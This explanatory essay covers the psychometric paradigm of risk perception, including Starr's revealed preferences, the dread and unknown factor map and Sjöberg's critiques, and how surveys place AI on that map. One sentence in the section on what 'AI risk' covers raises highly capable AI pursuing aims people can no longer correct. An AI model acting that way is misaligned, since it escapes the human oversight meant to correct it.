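# Dread, familiarity and the perception of AI risk

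## What the psychometric paradigm is and why it was applied to AI

The psychometric paradigm is a method for studying how people judge risk. Researchers ask people to rate how risky various activities and technologies are, and then ask about the qualities of each, such as whether it is new, whether it arouses dread, and whether a careful person can avoid the harm. They then use statistics to find which qualities go with a high risk rating. Psychologists in Oregon, including Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, developed the method in the 1970s and applied it to technologies such as nuclear power and pesticides. Other researchers have since used it to study avian flu, genetically modified food, financial decisions and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI).

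The method grew out of the question of why people fear some technologies far more than their death tolls would suggest. Nuclear power is the standard case. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?*, updated in 2022, compares deaths per unit of electricity. A European town of 150,000 people uses about one terawatt-hour a year. If coal supplied all of it, at least 25 people would die early each year, most of them from air pollution. If nuclear power supplied it, one person would die every 33 years. The nuclear figure includes 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima, while the coal figure assumes European pollution controls, so the worldwide gap is probably wider. The failure of the Banqiao dam in China in 1975 killed about 171,000 people, some sixty times as many as the two reactor accidents together, but it is less widely known.

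People are wrong, to some extent, about how many deaths different hazards cause. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) described studies in which college students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judged how often 41 causes of death occur. They overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones, and they thought accidents killed as many people as diseases, when diseases kill about 15 times as many.

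But mistaken estimates of deaths cannot explain why people rate nuclear power as so risky. *Lesson 2 Background Notes*, a US Energy Department teaching sheet, gives figures from research done in 1976. The technical estimate for nuclear power is about 100 American deaths a year. League members put it at 20 and students at 27, the lowest figure either group gave for any of 30 activities and technologies, including skiing and power mowers. Yet people rate nuclear power among the riskiest. When Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, asked a different group of Americans about the same 30 items in 2013, only handguns scored higher for risk. So people are not judging nuclear power's risk by the number of deaths they expect in an ordinary year.

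### Starr's attempt to read acceptable risk from the record

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, dean of the engineering school at the University of California, Los Angeles, had studied which risks society accepts, using accident statistics and economic data rather than people's stated opinions. He reasoned that a society settles over time on the risks it will accept in return for benefits, so these data record its choices. In this approach, which economists call revealed preference, the analyst infers what people want from what they do. Otway and Cohen (1975) pointed out in *Revealed Preferences* that it assumes national accident records are good enough to reveal consistent patterns, and that the preferences behind them last long enough to predict later ones.

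Starr expressed the risk of each activity as deaths per hour of exposure and the benefit as dollars per person. For electricity, he estimated how much national income would disappear without it and arrived at roughly $1,000 a head. He then plotted risk against benefit, with separate curves for voluntary and involuntary activities. From the gap between the curves he drew his best-known conclusion, that the public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones that bring the same benefit. He also concluded that the acceptable risk rises with about the cube of the benefit, so that doubling the benefit would make the acceptable risk eight times as great. The death rate from disease seemed to him to work as a psychological yardstick, since more and more Americans took to cars as the risk of driving fell towards that rate.

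Starr hedged these results, but people who cited him often did not. Otway and Cohen complained that some treated his curves almost as laws of human behaviour, and they repeated the analysis on his data. Part of the cube rule rested on miners' wages, which rose with the danger of the work. But miners earn most of their pay for the work itself, and when Otway and Cohen subtracted a basic wage of $2 an hour, the extra pay rose roughly linearly with danger. For voluntary activities, a power of 1.8 fitted the data better than a cube.

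The involuntary curve was less reliable. It had only four points (motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards), and Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so that point's position along the benefit axis was arbitrary. In a fit to the other three points, risk rose with roughly the sixth power of benefit. The refitted voluntary and involuntary curves crossed, so there is no single ratio between them, and Otway and Cohen called any such number speculative. But they accepted that personal control and the chance to avoid exposure are important to what people will tolerate. The direction of Starr's finding therefore holds, but the figure of 1,000 deserves little weight.

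A better curve could not fix a deeper problem. Accident records show the risks people ran, but not what they believed those risks to be or whether they had the information, money or alternatives to choose otherwise. For example, breathing smoke from a nearby power station does not mean that a person approves of it.

### Asking people directly

In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein, Stephen Read and Barbara Combs put Starr's question, "How safe is safe enough?", to 76 members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands. They asked about 30 items, including nuclear power, pesticides, handguns, bicycles, surgery and police work.

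Fox-Glassman and Weber later copied the procedure almost word for word. One group judged the risk of dying as a consequence of each item, and another judged the item's benefit to society. Each group ranked the items, gave the lowest a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so that a 20 meant twice the risk or benefit. Risk included indirect harm, such as the deaths of coal miners in the case of electricity. Everyone then judged whether each item's present risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer or riskier it could be. Dividing the risk score by that factor gives an acceptable level. In the 2013 version, nuclear power scored 64 for risk, and the people who had rated risk wanted it about 2.5 times safer, so its acceptable level was about 25. Finally, participants rated every item on nine seven-point scales for qualities such as dread, newness and control.

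The researchers conceded in the instructions that the task was "difficult, if not impossible", and compared it to voting on laws about nuclear power or highway safety, where nobody has all the information either.

The answers contradicted the assumption Starr's method most depended on, that the risks a society lives with are the risks it accepts. Participants thought most present risks were too high, and their ratings of present risk had little systematic relation to their ratings of benefit. Risk and benefit rose together only when participants adjusted the risks to levels they would accept. People wanted greater risks to bring greater benefits, but did not think existing risks followed that pattern. The nine qualities helped predict how much risk people would accept for a given benefit. They reduced to two broad factors, which later studies named dread risk and unknown risk.

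The 76 civic-minded Oregonians did not represent the American public. Neither did the 83 people whom Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs, though they were a more varied group. Still, the order in which people ranked the risks had hardly changed in some 35 years, which suggests that the ratings reflect something more durable than the mood of the 1970s. One drawback of questionnaires is that the answers commit nobody to anything, whereas Starr's data came from decisions that people had made in the real world.

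### Basic terms

A hazard is any activity, substance or technology that can cause harm. A technical risk estimate quantifies that harm, typically by multiplying the probability of an event by the size of its effects (Clahsen, van Kamp and colleagues, 2018, *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?*). Perceived risk is how risky people judge the hazard to be.

The line between technical risk assessment and risk perception is not always clear. The technical estimate for motor vehicles, about 50,000 American deaths a year in the 1970s, comes largely from counting. Slovic and colleagues pointed out that for a hazard with no such record, analysts must work from theoretical models such as fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways a system can fail, and someone has to decide which branches to include. In the 1976 figures, the technical estimates for nuclear power ranged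 from 16 to 600 deaths a year, and the figure of 100 is an average of them. Clahsen and colleagues suggest that one could regard technical risk assessment as a special, systematic kind of risk perception. That is a fair warning, but it should not obscure the difference between a hazard with a death count and one without.

In the 1978 questionnaire, dread is a gut reaction, rated on a scale from risks that people have learned to live with and can think about fairly calmly to risks that fill them with dread. Controllability is how far people think they or others can prevent or limit the harm. The 1978 wording was narrower, covering only whether a person exposed to the hazard could avoid death or serious injury by "personal skill or diligence". A driver has some control in this sense and an airline passenger has almost none, although the airline and its regulator have a great deal. With AI,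 the difference between control by the user, the company and the government matters constantly, and a single rating of "control" does not distinguish between them.

Familiarity is the most troublesome term because it can mean either direct experience of a hazard or knowledge about it, and a person can have a lot of one and little of the other. The 1978 scales covered neither very directly. Participants judged whether a risk was new or old, and how precisely scientists and the people exposed to it knew it, but they did not have to report their own experience with the hazard. Studies of AI more often measure how much people use it or have heard about it, so two findings about "familiarity" may not be about the same thing.

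Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities people state and how often they turn out to be right. Slovic and colleagues asked people to choose which of two causes of death was more common and to state the odds that they had chosen correctly. Answers given at odds of 100 to 1 should have been right about 99% of the time, but only 73% were. Even at odds of a million to one or more, only 90% were right. Perceived risk on its own has no calibration in this sense, because a score of 64 for nuclear power does not predict anything that a later count could check.

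A layperson has no special training in a hazard and doesn't regularly work with it. A practitioner works with the technology, whether or not they study its risks. An expert is anyone a particular study classes as one, and the criterion can be anything from a professional qualification to a paper at a machine-learning conference. A programmer who uses AI all day is a practitioner, while a scientist who designs AI models may count as an expert in a survey without ever having studied how such models cause harm. Expert status also does not guarantee calibration. Slovic and colleagues cited a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could go before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and none of the ranges did.

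### Why AI, and what "AI risk" covers

AI resembles nuclear power and genetic engineering in the 1970s, hazards whose risks Slovic and colleagues thought could not be assessed without judgment. The worst harms AI might cause have no accident record, so a revealed-preference study like Starr's would have almost no data. Starr's assumption that past preferences predict future ones also looks especially weak for a technology that changes from month to month. A questionnaire can still be used, because it needs only people who have an opinion. Unlike in the nuclear dispute, some of the loudest warnings about AI come from people who build it.

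In surveys and rating studies, "AI risk" may mean a chatbot that gives a wrong drug dose, hiring software that is biased against some applicants, faked videos, or large-scale job loss. It may also mean loss of human control, in which highly capable AI systems pursue aims that people can no longer correct. Some researchers take seriously the possibility that, in the worst case, this could lead to human extinction.

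The breadth of "AI" matters because people need a specific thing to rate, and "AI", like "radiation", covers many different things. X-rays and nuclear power were both on the 1978 list and both involve radiation, but in the 2013 ratings X-rays scored 20 for risk and nuclear power 64. If the researchers had asked about "radiation", the score would have described neither, and they would not have known which of the two each person had in mind.

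The individual scales have the same problem. People who consult a chatbot accept the risk of errors voluntarily and can check its answers. Job applicants, however, may not know that software has screened their applications, and being careful does not protect anyone from a system that has escaped human control. Respondents who give AI a single rating for voluntariness or control have to average over all these cases. The 1978 study defined risk as the risk of dying, which does not fit job loss. Its participants could also think of harm in a typical year, but the worst outcomes that people fear from AI would happen at most once.

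When researchers don't name the harm, comparisons between groups are the hardest results to interpret. If laypeople rate AI as riskier than practitioners do, the two groups may disagree about the same harm, or the laypeople may be thinking of their jobs while the practitioners think of software bugs. Average ratings alone don't show which is true.

The psychometric method is best suited to studying what makes AI feel risky, provided the survey items are specific enough. It is harder to settle whether working with AI improves a person's judgment of its risks. Practitioners may be calm because they know more, or because their concern has fallen without evidence to justify it. Telling these apart requires an outside check, such as a record of forecasts. Gaps between experts and the public are easy to measure but hard to interpret. The public may be misinformed, the experts may be overconfident,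 or both may have the facts right and care about different harms.

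## How ratings of hazards become a map of dread and unknown risk

Researchers usually map the qualities people see in hazards, with dread on one axis and unknown risk on the other. They draw the map from averages, and much of the dispute about the method is about what the averages leave out.

### From ratings to two factors

Researchers first choose the hazards. The 1978 list mixed technologies with sports, jobs and medical treatments, and the mixture matters because every later step compares the hazards with one another. Participants then rate each hazard's overall risk and, separately, its qualities. The table below gives the nine original scales, with the averages that Fox-Glassman and Weber obtained for nuclear power and bicycles in 2013, after dropping eight people who had not read the instructions. The last two columns belong to a later step.

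| Scale | 1 means | 7 means | Nuclear power | Bicycles | Loading on unknown factor | Loading on dread factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | voluntary | involuntary | 5.1 | 1.8 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Immediacy | death is immediate | death comes later | 4.4 | 3.1 | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Known to those exposed | known precisely | not known | 3.6 | 2.2 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Known to science | known precisely | not known | 2.5 | 2.3 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
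| Control by those exposed | uncontrollable | controllable | 2.2 | 5.4 | −0.34 | −0.88 |
| Newness | new | old | 3.7 | 6.4 | −0.88 | −0.31 |
| Chronic or catastrophic | kills one at a time | kills many at once | 6.0 | 2.3 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Common or dread | people are calm about it | people dread it | 5.3 | 1.6 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Severity | certain not to be fatal | certain to be fatal | 5.7 | 3.4 | −0.70 | 0.67 |

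Next, the researchers average the ratings across people. Seventy-five people rating 30 hazards on nine scales produce 20,250 ratings, which averaging reduces to 270, one for each hazard on each scale. The rest of the analysis uses only these averages, so it does not reflect differences between individuals.

They then correlate each pair of scales across the hazards. A correlation of 1 means two scales rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means they have no linear relation, and −1 means one falls exactly as the other rises. Many of the nine scales overlap heavily. In 2013 dread and severity correlated at 0.75, so the hazards people dreaded were mostly ones they thought likely to kill. Where people thought science knew little about a risk, they also thought those exposed to it knew little (0.85). People saw little personal control over risks that are not chosen (−0.80, negative because the two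 scales run in opposite directions).

The nine scales overlap so much that a few weighted sums of them capture most of the variation between hazards. Principal component analysis finds these sums. The analyst first rescales each scale to have a variance of 1 across the hazards, so that the total variance is 9. The first component is the weighted sum that varies most from hazard to hazard, with the overall size of the weights fixed. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the earlier ones. In 2013 the first component had a variance of 4.23, or 47% of the total, and the second had 3.31, or 37%. Together they captured 84% of the variation, and a third would have added only 6%.

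A loading is the correlation between a scale and a component. The scales for delay, newness and poor understanding load on one component, which researchers call unknown risk. (Newness has a negative loading because a 7 on that scale means old.) The scales for uncontrollability, catastrophic potential and dread load on the other, called dread risk, and voluntariness loads about equally on both. Researchers chose these names by interpreting the loadings, since the calculation produces only numbers. Strict factor analysis, unlike principal component analysis, assumes that a few hidden variables produce the ratings, with some noise specific to each scale. Risk researchers often use principal components and call the results factors anyway.

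To draw the map, the analyst uses each hazard's average ratings to compute its scores on the two factors, then plots the hazard as a point. Some researchers rotate the axes first, so that each scale loads mainly on one of them. The rotation doesn't change the points' positions relative to one another.

In 1978, Fischhoff and colleagues called their two factors "technological risk" and "severity". The dread scale loaded on both, at 0.67 and 0.60. Later studies produced a clear dread axis.

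### The 1987 map

Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk*, published in *Science* in 1987, made the map famous. It placed 81 hazards, from caffeine to nuclear war, using ratings on 18 characteristics. The new characteristics included whether a risk threatens future generations, whether it is growing, whether people can easily reduce it and whether the same people bear the risks and enjoy the benefits. Dread combined most of the 18, while unknown risk combined five: unobservable, unknown to those exposed, delayed, new and unknown to science.

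Nuclear reactor accidents and radioactive waste were far into the quarter of the map where both dread and unknown risk are high. So was DNA technology, then the name for genetic engineering, although it had no record of disasters. Chemicals were too scattered for the category to have a single place on the map. People saw the risks of saccharin, nitrites and water chlorination as poorly understood but did not dread them much. Pesticides, asbestos and the industrial chemicals known as PCBs were dreaded more. Nerve gas was dreaded but well understood, as were large dams and commercial aviation. Bicycles, power mowers and recreational boating were neither dreaded nor poorly understood.

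Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein's *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, a review from the early 1980s that includes the same map, reports that a hazard's position on it predicts laypeople's attitudes quite well, and that dread matters most. The further a hazard lies towards the dread end, the riskier laypeople think it is and the more they want its risk reduced and strictly regulated. Experts' risk ratings were much less closely related to a hazard's position on the map.

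People saw nuclear power as very risky partly because they imagined many deaths in a bad year. *Rating the Risks* (1979), by the same three researchers, asked participants how many more deaths each hazard would cause in a disastrous year than in an average one. For nuclear power, almost 40% gave answers that implied more than 10,000 deaths, and over a quarter implied 100,000 or more. A US government safety study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a one in two million chance of happening in a given year. People could therefore expect few deaths from nuclear power next year and still think it very risky. Most of the 30 hazards had little potential for disaster, so this does not explain all the ratings.

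The two axes also depend on how researchers ask about hazards. Slovic and colleagues described work by Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky, who asked people how similar pairs of hazards were instead of having them rate each hazard on scales. People grouped homicide with war and terrorism, though its ratings on the standard scales were very different. In a survey about hazardous industrial sites, people answering in their own words did not mention the welfare of future generations, though other studies had found concern about it when they asked participants directly. Slovic and colleagues concluded that people have no single mental map of hazards. They also left open whether the two factors would appear within one category, such as different kinds of railway accident. Comparing one harm from AI with another requires an answer to that question.

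### Tests on 1,004 risks and on two epidemics

Thirty hazards are few for a model with nine predictors, and a list that researchers pick by hand may reflect their own idea of what matters. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, assembled a much larger collection, the Basel Risk Norms. They selected 1,004 possible sources of risk from about 10,000 nouns and verbs, using human votes and a computer measure of similarity in meaning. One sample of 1,506 people rated overall risk, and another of 2,360 rated the nine qualities, so each source received roughly 150 ratings of risk and 47 on each quality. Using separate samples kept one person's general alarm about a hazard from pushing up both ratings.

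The nine scales predicted 81.8% of the variance in average perceived risk among risks that Hussain and colleagues had held back when fitting the model. In the much smaller 2013 data, the nine scales accounted for 82% of the variance, but the two factors alone accounted for only 60%. Condensing the nine scales into two factors therefore loses a good deal of what predicts perceived risk.

The Basel data supported the two-factor map less well. The dominant component combined dread, fatality and related qualities, and it correlated with perceived risk at 0.82. The second component was barely larger than the third, fourth or fifth, and it was not a clean unknown factor, because newness and being known to those exposed were linked at least as closely to the dominant component. The choice of items may be one reason. The 1978 list included several hazards, such as food colouring and spray cans, that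 seemed obscure but not very dangerous, and such hazards help to separate the two factors. A list of a thousand everyday words may contain proportionately fewer of them.

Hussain and colleagues also predicted perceived risk without the nine scales, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a word's meaning. Some embeddings came from large bodies of text and others from a study in which people said what a word brought to mind. The best combination explained 79.4% of the variance, about as much as the scales. The scales and word associations together explained 91.0%, so the scales had missed something that people share about these hazards. Further analysis linked it to the feelings a word arouses and how common the word is.

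*Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026), from the State University of New York at Buffalo, examined the nine scales with survey data on Americans' perceptions of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. For all four, catastrophe, dread and fatality formed a dread factor, and the two scales about knowledge formed an unknown factor. But for two of the four, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor. A map with only two axes would hide the difference between a disease that people dread and one they feel unable to avoid.

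The two studies tested different things. The Basel correlations were calculated across hazards, whereas a factor analysis of a single hazard, such as mpox, can only use correlations across people. A pattern that holds across hazards need not hold across the people rating one of them.

### What averaging hides

Lennart Sjöberg, a psychologist at the Stockholm School of Economics, centred his case against the model on this difference. In *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches* (1996), he argued that the model explains only about 20% of the variance in perceived risk, and that it appears to explain more because of a "statistical illusion" produced by analysing averages. In *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* (2002), he identified the error as the ecological fallacy, which is drawing conclusions about individuals from figures for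 groups.

A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose each hazard has a typical level, the same for dread as for risk, and these levels have a variance of 1 across hazards. Each person's dread rating is the typical level plus personal noise with a variance of 3, and their risk rating is the same level plus separate noise, also with a variance of 3. The noise stands for individual opinions, careless answers and different ways of using the scale.

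Every individual rating then has a variance of 1 + 3 = 4. Dread and risk ratings share only the part that comes from the hazard, so their covariance is 1 and their correlation is 1/4. Dread therefore explains (1/4)², or about 6%, of the variance in individual risk ratings. Averaging over *n* people reduces the noise variance to 3/*n*, and the correlation becomes 1/(1 + 3/*n*). With 10 people it is 0.77, and with 100 it is 0.97, so the average dread rating from 100 people explains 94% of the variance in their average risk rating.

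Both percentages are correct, and they come from the same ratings. The 94% concerns differences between hazards, such as why nuclear power scores higher than bicycles, while the 6% measures how well a person's dread of a hazard predicts their own risk rating of it. In this example, the people who dread nuclear power most are no more likely than anyone else to rate it as very risky, because the noise in the dread ratings is independent of the noise in the risk ratings. The averages would look almost the same even if individuals' dread and risk ratings were strongly linked.

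Participants disagreed a good deal in their ratings. Kendall's coefficient of concordance, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement, was 0.50 for ratings of risk in 1978 and 0.37 in the more varied 2013 sample.

The usual reply is that the model was meant to explain why hazards differ, not why people differ. Slovic and colleagues had acknowledged that averaging loses information about individuals but makes comparisons between technologies more stable. That trade-off makes sense for an official who wants to know why the public resists one power source more than another. But the researchers also hoped that a theory valid for a group would hold for many of its members, and they tested this on 95 laypeople. The table shows how each rating correlates with perceived risk, first across hazards, using average ratings, and then across people rating the same hazard.

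| Rating | Between 30 hazards | Between people, average over the 30 | Between people, nuclear power | Between people, bicycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dread | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Severity | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Catastrophic potential | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Newness (7 = old) | 0.05 | −0.09 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Wish for less risk | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.48 |

Slovic and colleagues called this "modest support" for applying the theory to individuals, which is fair for severity but overstates the support for dread. They pointed out that correlations can be low even if the theory is right. If everyone dreads nuclear power, for instance, differences in dread cannot explain differences in anything else. They cited a study of nuclear power by Gerald Gardner and colleagues, who had deliberately recruited people likely to disagree, including Sierra Club members, Rotary Club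 members, carwash attendants and nuclear engineers. Across these 367 people, many of the familiar relationships reappeared.

Critics of averaged ratings usually stopped averaging and, at the same time, switched from comparing hazards to comparing people. In *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007) separated these changes using ratings from Santiago, Chile, and found that each reduced the model's explanatory power by a similar amount. "Illusion" is therefore too strong a word for that power, since much of the drop comes from comparing people instead of hazards. Bronfman and colleagues also found that hazards' positions on an averaged map could help predict individual participants' risk ratings. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) likewise found that the standard factors explain differences between people better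 than critics had supposed.

Sjöberg's objection is strongest when someone uses the map to describe a person. Marris, Langford and colleagues (1997), in *Exploring the "Psychometric Paradigm"*, questioned the related assumption that qualities such as dread belong to the hazard itself, since people may disagree about which hazards have them. Langford, Marris and colleagues (1999), in *Simultaneous Analysis of Individual and Aggregate Responses in Psychometric Data*, used multilevel models, which estimate variation between hazards and between people together. For AI, a map may help to explain why people fear some uses more than others, but it cannot show whether people who use AI every day fear it less than those who do not.

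Average ratings can also be ambiguous when a survey does not specify whose risk to rate. Sjöberg found that people usually rate a risk as greater for others than for themselves, especially where they think they have control, as with smoking. Without that instruction, they seem to rate the risk to others. But for technologies, over which people feel little control, he found that support for government action depended more on the risk they saw to themselves. A single score from such a survey may therefore miss the judgment that matters most for policy.

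### Does novelty matter, and does dread cause anything?

In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, Sjöberg (2006) argued that the model had led officials to expect public hostility to any new or dreaded technology, and that officials gave both qualities too much weight.

He is largely right about novelty. In the table above, newness had almost no correlation with perceived risk, either between hazards or between people. Nuclear power had lost much of its novelty by 2013, when it ranked only tenth of the 30 items on the unknown factor, but it still had the second-highest risk score. In the same data, once Fox-Glassman and Weber had taken dread into account, hazards further towards the unknown end received lower risk ratings. Food colouring and preservatives are typical. People did not find them very risky, even though they thought that those exposed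 knew little about the risks.

One result seems to contradict him. When Fox-Glassman and Weber predicted risk from all nine scales at once, each one-point step towards "new" added 14.4 points to the risk score. But each step towards "controllable" added 14.7 points, the opposite of what the dread factor would lead us to expect, and the dread scale itself had no reliable effect. With nine overlapping scales and only 30 hazards, the estimate for any single scale is unstable. Newness alone is a poor reason to expect people to find a technology risky.

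Sjöberg's case against dread is less conclusive. He argued that dread is probably a result of thinking something risky rather than a cause of it, and he complained that researchers had treated correlations as if they revealed causes. The complaint is fair, since a person may dread nuclear power because they think it could kill thousands, and a survey taken at one time cannot show which came first. The 1978 question was also about whether "people" dread the hazard, so respondents may have reported what they believed about others. Dread still describes how hazards cluster, because dread, fatality and catastrophe go together in the 2013 ratings and in all four parts of the Buffalo study. But it remains unproven that making a hazard less dreadful would make people think it less risky.

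### Tampering with nature

Sjöberg's main addition to the model was the idea that people judge some technologies as unnatural or immoral interference with the world. *Perceived risk and tampering with nature* (Sjöberg, 2000) tested this idea in two large surveys of the general public, one about nuclear waste and the other about an accident like Chernobyl. Tampering with nature predicted perceived risk much better than the standard qualities did, and when he entered them all in one equation, the standard qualities lost most or all of their predictive power.

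The finding extends beyond nuclear risks. In *Tampering with Nature* (2021), a systematic review, Hoogendoorn, Sütterlin and Siegrist reported that the idea of tampering with nature strongly predicts risk perception and acceptance for various technologies, and is sometimes the strongest predictor. But they also found that researchers had no clear definition or standard measure of it, and often used it interchangeably with naturalness. They suggested that it is also related to morality and controllability, and the original nine scales already included a form of control. In *The Aversion to Tampering with Nature (ATN) Scale* (2020), Raimi, Wolske and colleagues developed a short questionnaire that they described as the first direct measure of discomfort with tampering with nature.

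Tampering with nature may predict perceived risk partly because the two judgments overlap. Someone who calls nuclear power an immoral interference with nature has already condemned it and is unlikely to rate it safe. Sjöberg's own objection to dread also applies here, because people may come to see a technology as unnatural after they have decided that it is dangerous. There is a good case for including tampering with nature among the scales, particularly for technologies that alter living things or the climate, but the surveys do not show that it is the deeper cause of the fear.

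The same caution applies to Sjöberg's replacement model. In 1996 he reported that attitude to the technology, general sensitivity to risks and a judgment of a specific risk explained well over 60% of the variance in perceived risk of nuclear waste among a representative sample of Swedes. *Factors in Risk Perception* (Sjöberg, 2000) reported well over 30 to 40% for a version of the model that used specific fear. Both figures are higher than the 20% he had found for the standard model. But two of the three predictors in the 1996 version are judgments about risk or sensitivity to it, so part of the gain comes from using some judgments of risk to predict another.

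### Trust and worldview

The ratings on the map concern the hazard, but people also judge those who manage it. Around 1990 Slovic and others proposed that trust was the missing factor, reasonably expecting people who trust regulators and companies to accept their assurances of safety. In most of the studies Sjöberg reviewed, however, trust explained only about 10% of the variance in perceived risk, less than its reputation suggested. One study had found a much stronger link, but Sjöberg attributed much of it to the use of the same kind of attitude question to measure both trust and risk.

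Sjöberg thought that trust in science mattered more than trust in experts or organisations. After two small Swedish communities voted in local referendums against further studies for a nuclear waste site, some residents said in interviews that they did not distrust the industry, the experts or the authorities, but still did not want the waste. Sjöberg suspected that they doubted whether science knew enough, and in his later surveys this doubt predicted perceived risk better than distrust of experts or organisations did. Officials cannot address this concern only by improving their reputation, because people may think the experts are honest and still believe that nobody understands the hazard.

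Cultural theory, which the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky applied to risk in 1982, holds that the values of the groups people belong to shape which hazards they fear. Someone who values equality may worry about nuclear power because large corporations run it, while someone who values hierarchy may worry more about social disorder. On their own, measures of these worldviews have predicted perceived risk only weakly. Sjöberg estimated in 1996 that they explained about 5% of its variance, and in 2000 that they explained no more than 5 to 10%.

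Worldview may still matter despite its weak direct effect on perceived risk if it shapes the qualities people see in a hazard. *Cultural values, risk characteristics, and risk perceptions of controversial issues* (2024) tested this with 629 French adults and adolescents, who rated hazards including nuclear power, genetically modified organisms, cannabis and coronavirus. Participants' cultural values were linked to whether they saw a hazard as dreadful or common, beneficial or costly, and affecting many people or few. Those qualities were linked in turn to how risky they thought the hazard was, though the pattern varied considerably between hazards. A single survey cannot establish that the values came first. If they did, two people could place the same hazard at different points on the map because they disagree about how society should be run, and more facts about the hazard might not bring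 their views closer.

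## Where AI falls on the map

Few researchers have asked people to rate AI on the scales that make up dread risk and unknown risk. In *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025) asked 300 Italian workers to do so. The workers rated generative AI, software that produces text, images or video on request, as much less understood than other digital hazards, about as dreadful, and less risky than most. AI therefore fell in the same quarter of the map as nuclear reactor accidents had in 1987, but without the high risk rating.

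### Papers that cite the method but measure something else

Many researchers have studied how risky people think AI is. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025) covers 64 studies of AI built for particular tasks, mostly in health, consumer behaviour and finance. These studies link perceived risk to factors including familiarity, trust and privacy. But the review found no systematic research on how people form these perceptions.

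Many papers cite the psychometric paradigm without using its scales. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) builds on it, but compares experts and the public on risk, benefit and overall value. In *Why do people resist AI-based autonomous cars?*, Park, Kim and Moon (2025) apply what they call the risk perception paradigm to a 2019 survey of 2,000 South Koreans, and measure perceived risk, benefit, trust, knowledge and image. *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk* replaces the paradigm's usual qualities with how objective a task is and how risky an error would be. In *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026), participants rated ten AI applications on risk and on their willingness to adopt them.

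These are sensible measures for predicting whether people will accept AI, but they cannot show whether a high risk rating comes from dread, novelty or lack of control.

Castelo and Ward (2021) came closer in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 221 Mechanical Turk workers to rate how consequential 27 tasks were, on a scale from −50 to 50, and treated the ratings as a parallel to dread. Diagnosing disease scored highest, at 39, while driving a car scored 26 and recommending music scored −18. But the instructions defined a consequential task as one where "doing well has serious consequences", so a task could score highly because of the good it might do. Hiring and firing employees scored 28, slightly more than driving, and it is hard to believe that people dread it the way they dread a reactor accident.

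### Generative AI among seven digital hazards

Carbone and colleagues recruited people in April 2025 through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. All of them used digital tools at work, and 156 of the 300 worked in information technology (IT). For each hazard, they read a short definition, rated the overall risk from 1 to 7, and then filled in nine seven-point scales.

Five of the scales made up the dread score: whether the harmful effects are uncontrollable, whether many people are exposed, and whether the risk is terrifying, fatal and involuntary. The other four made up the unknown score: whether the effects are delayed, whether the risk is new, and whether it is known to workers and to experts. The researchers decided in advance which scales belonged to which factor, whereas Fischhoff and colleagues had derived the grouping from the 1978 ratings. The researchers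 then tested whether their ratings fitted the two factors and called the fit acceptable, but did not report the figures.

The last two columns of the table show how closely each person's overall risk rating followed their dread and unknown scores for that hazard.

| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread | Unknown risk | Correlation of risk with dread | Correlation of risk with unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
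| Stealing login details | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 | 0.30 | −0.14 |
| Identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 | 0.40 | −0.07 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 | 0.32 | −0.17 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 | 0.44 | −0.10 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 | 0.26 | −0.04 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 | 0.47 | −0.05 |
| Browsing the internet | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 | 0.42 | 0.12 |

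Generative AI stands out only on unknown risk. Carbone and colleagues put it in the "high-dread and high-unknown quadrant", but its dread score was fourth of the seven and barely above their average of 4.35. Its unknown score was the highest, but only half a point above the middle of the scale. The article doesn't report separate results for the four scales behind that score, so we cannot tell whether people found AI unfamiliar mainly because it was new, which will change with time, or because they thought experts did not understand it either.

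People who dreaded generative AI more also rated it as riskier. This correlation (0.47) was the strongest of the seven and accounts for about 22% of the variation in risk ratings, close to the 20% that Sjöberg reported for the standard model. Risk ratings were almost unrelated to how unknown people thought AI was (−0.05). This agrees with the older finding that novelty is a poor guide to perceived risk, and it weakens any claim that people fear AI because they don't understand it.

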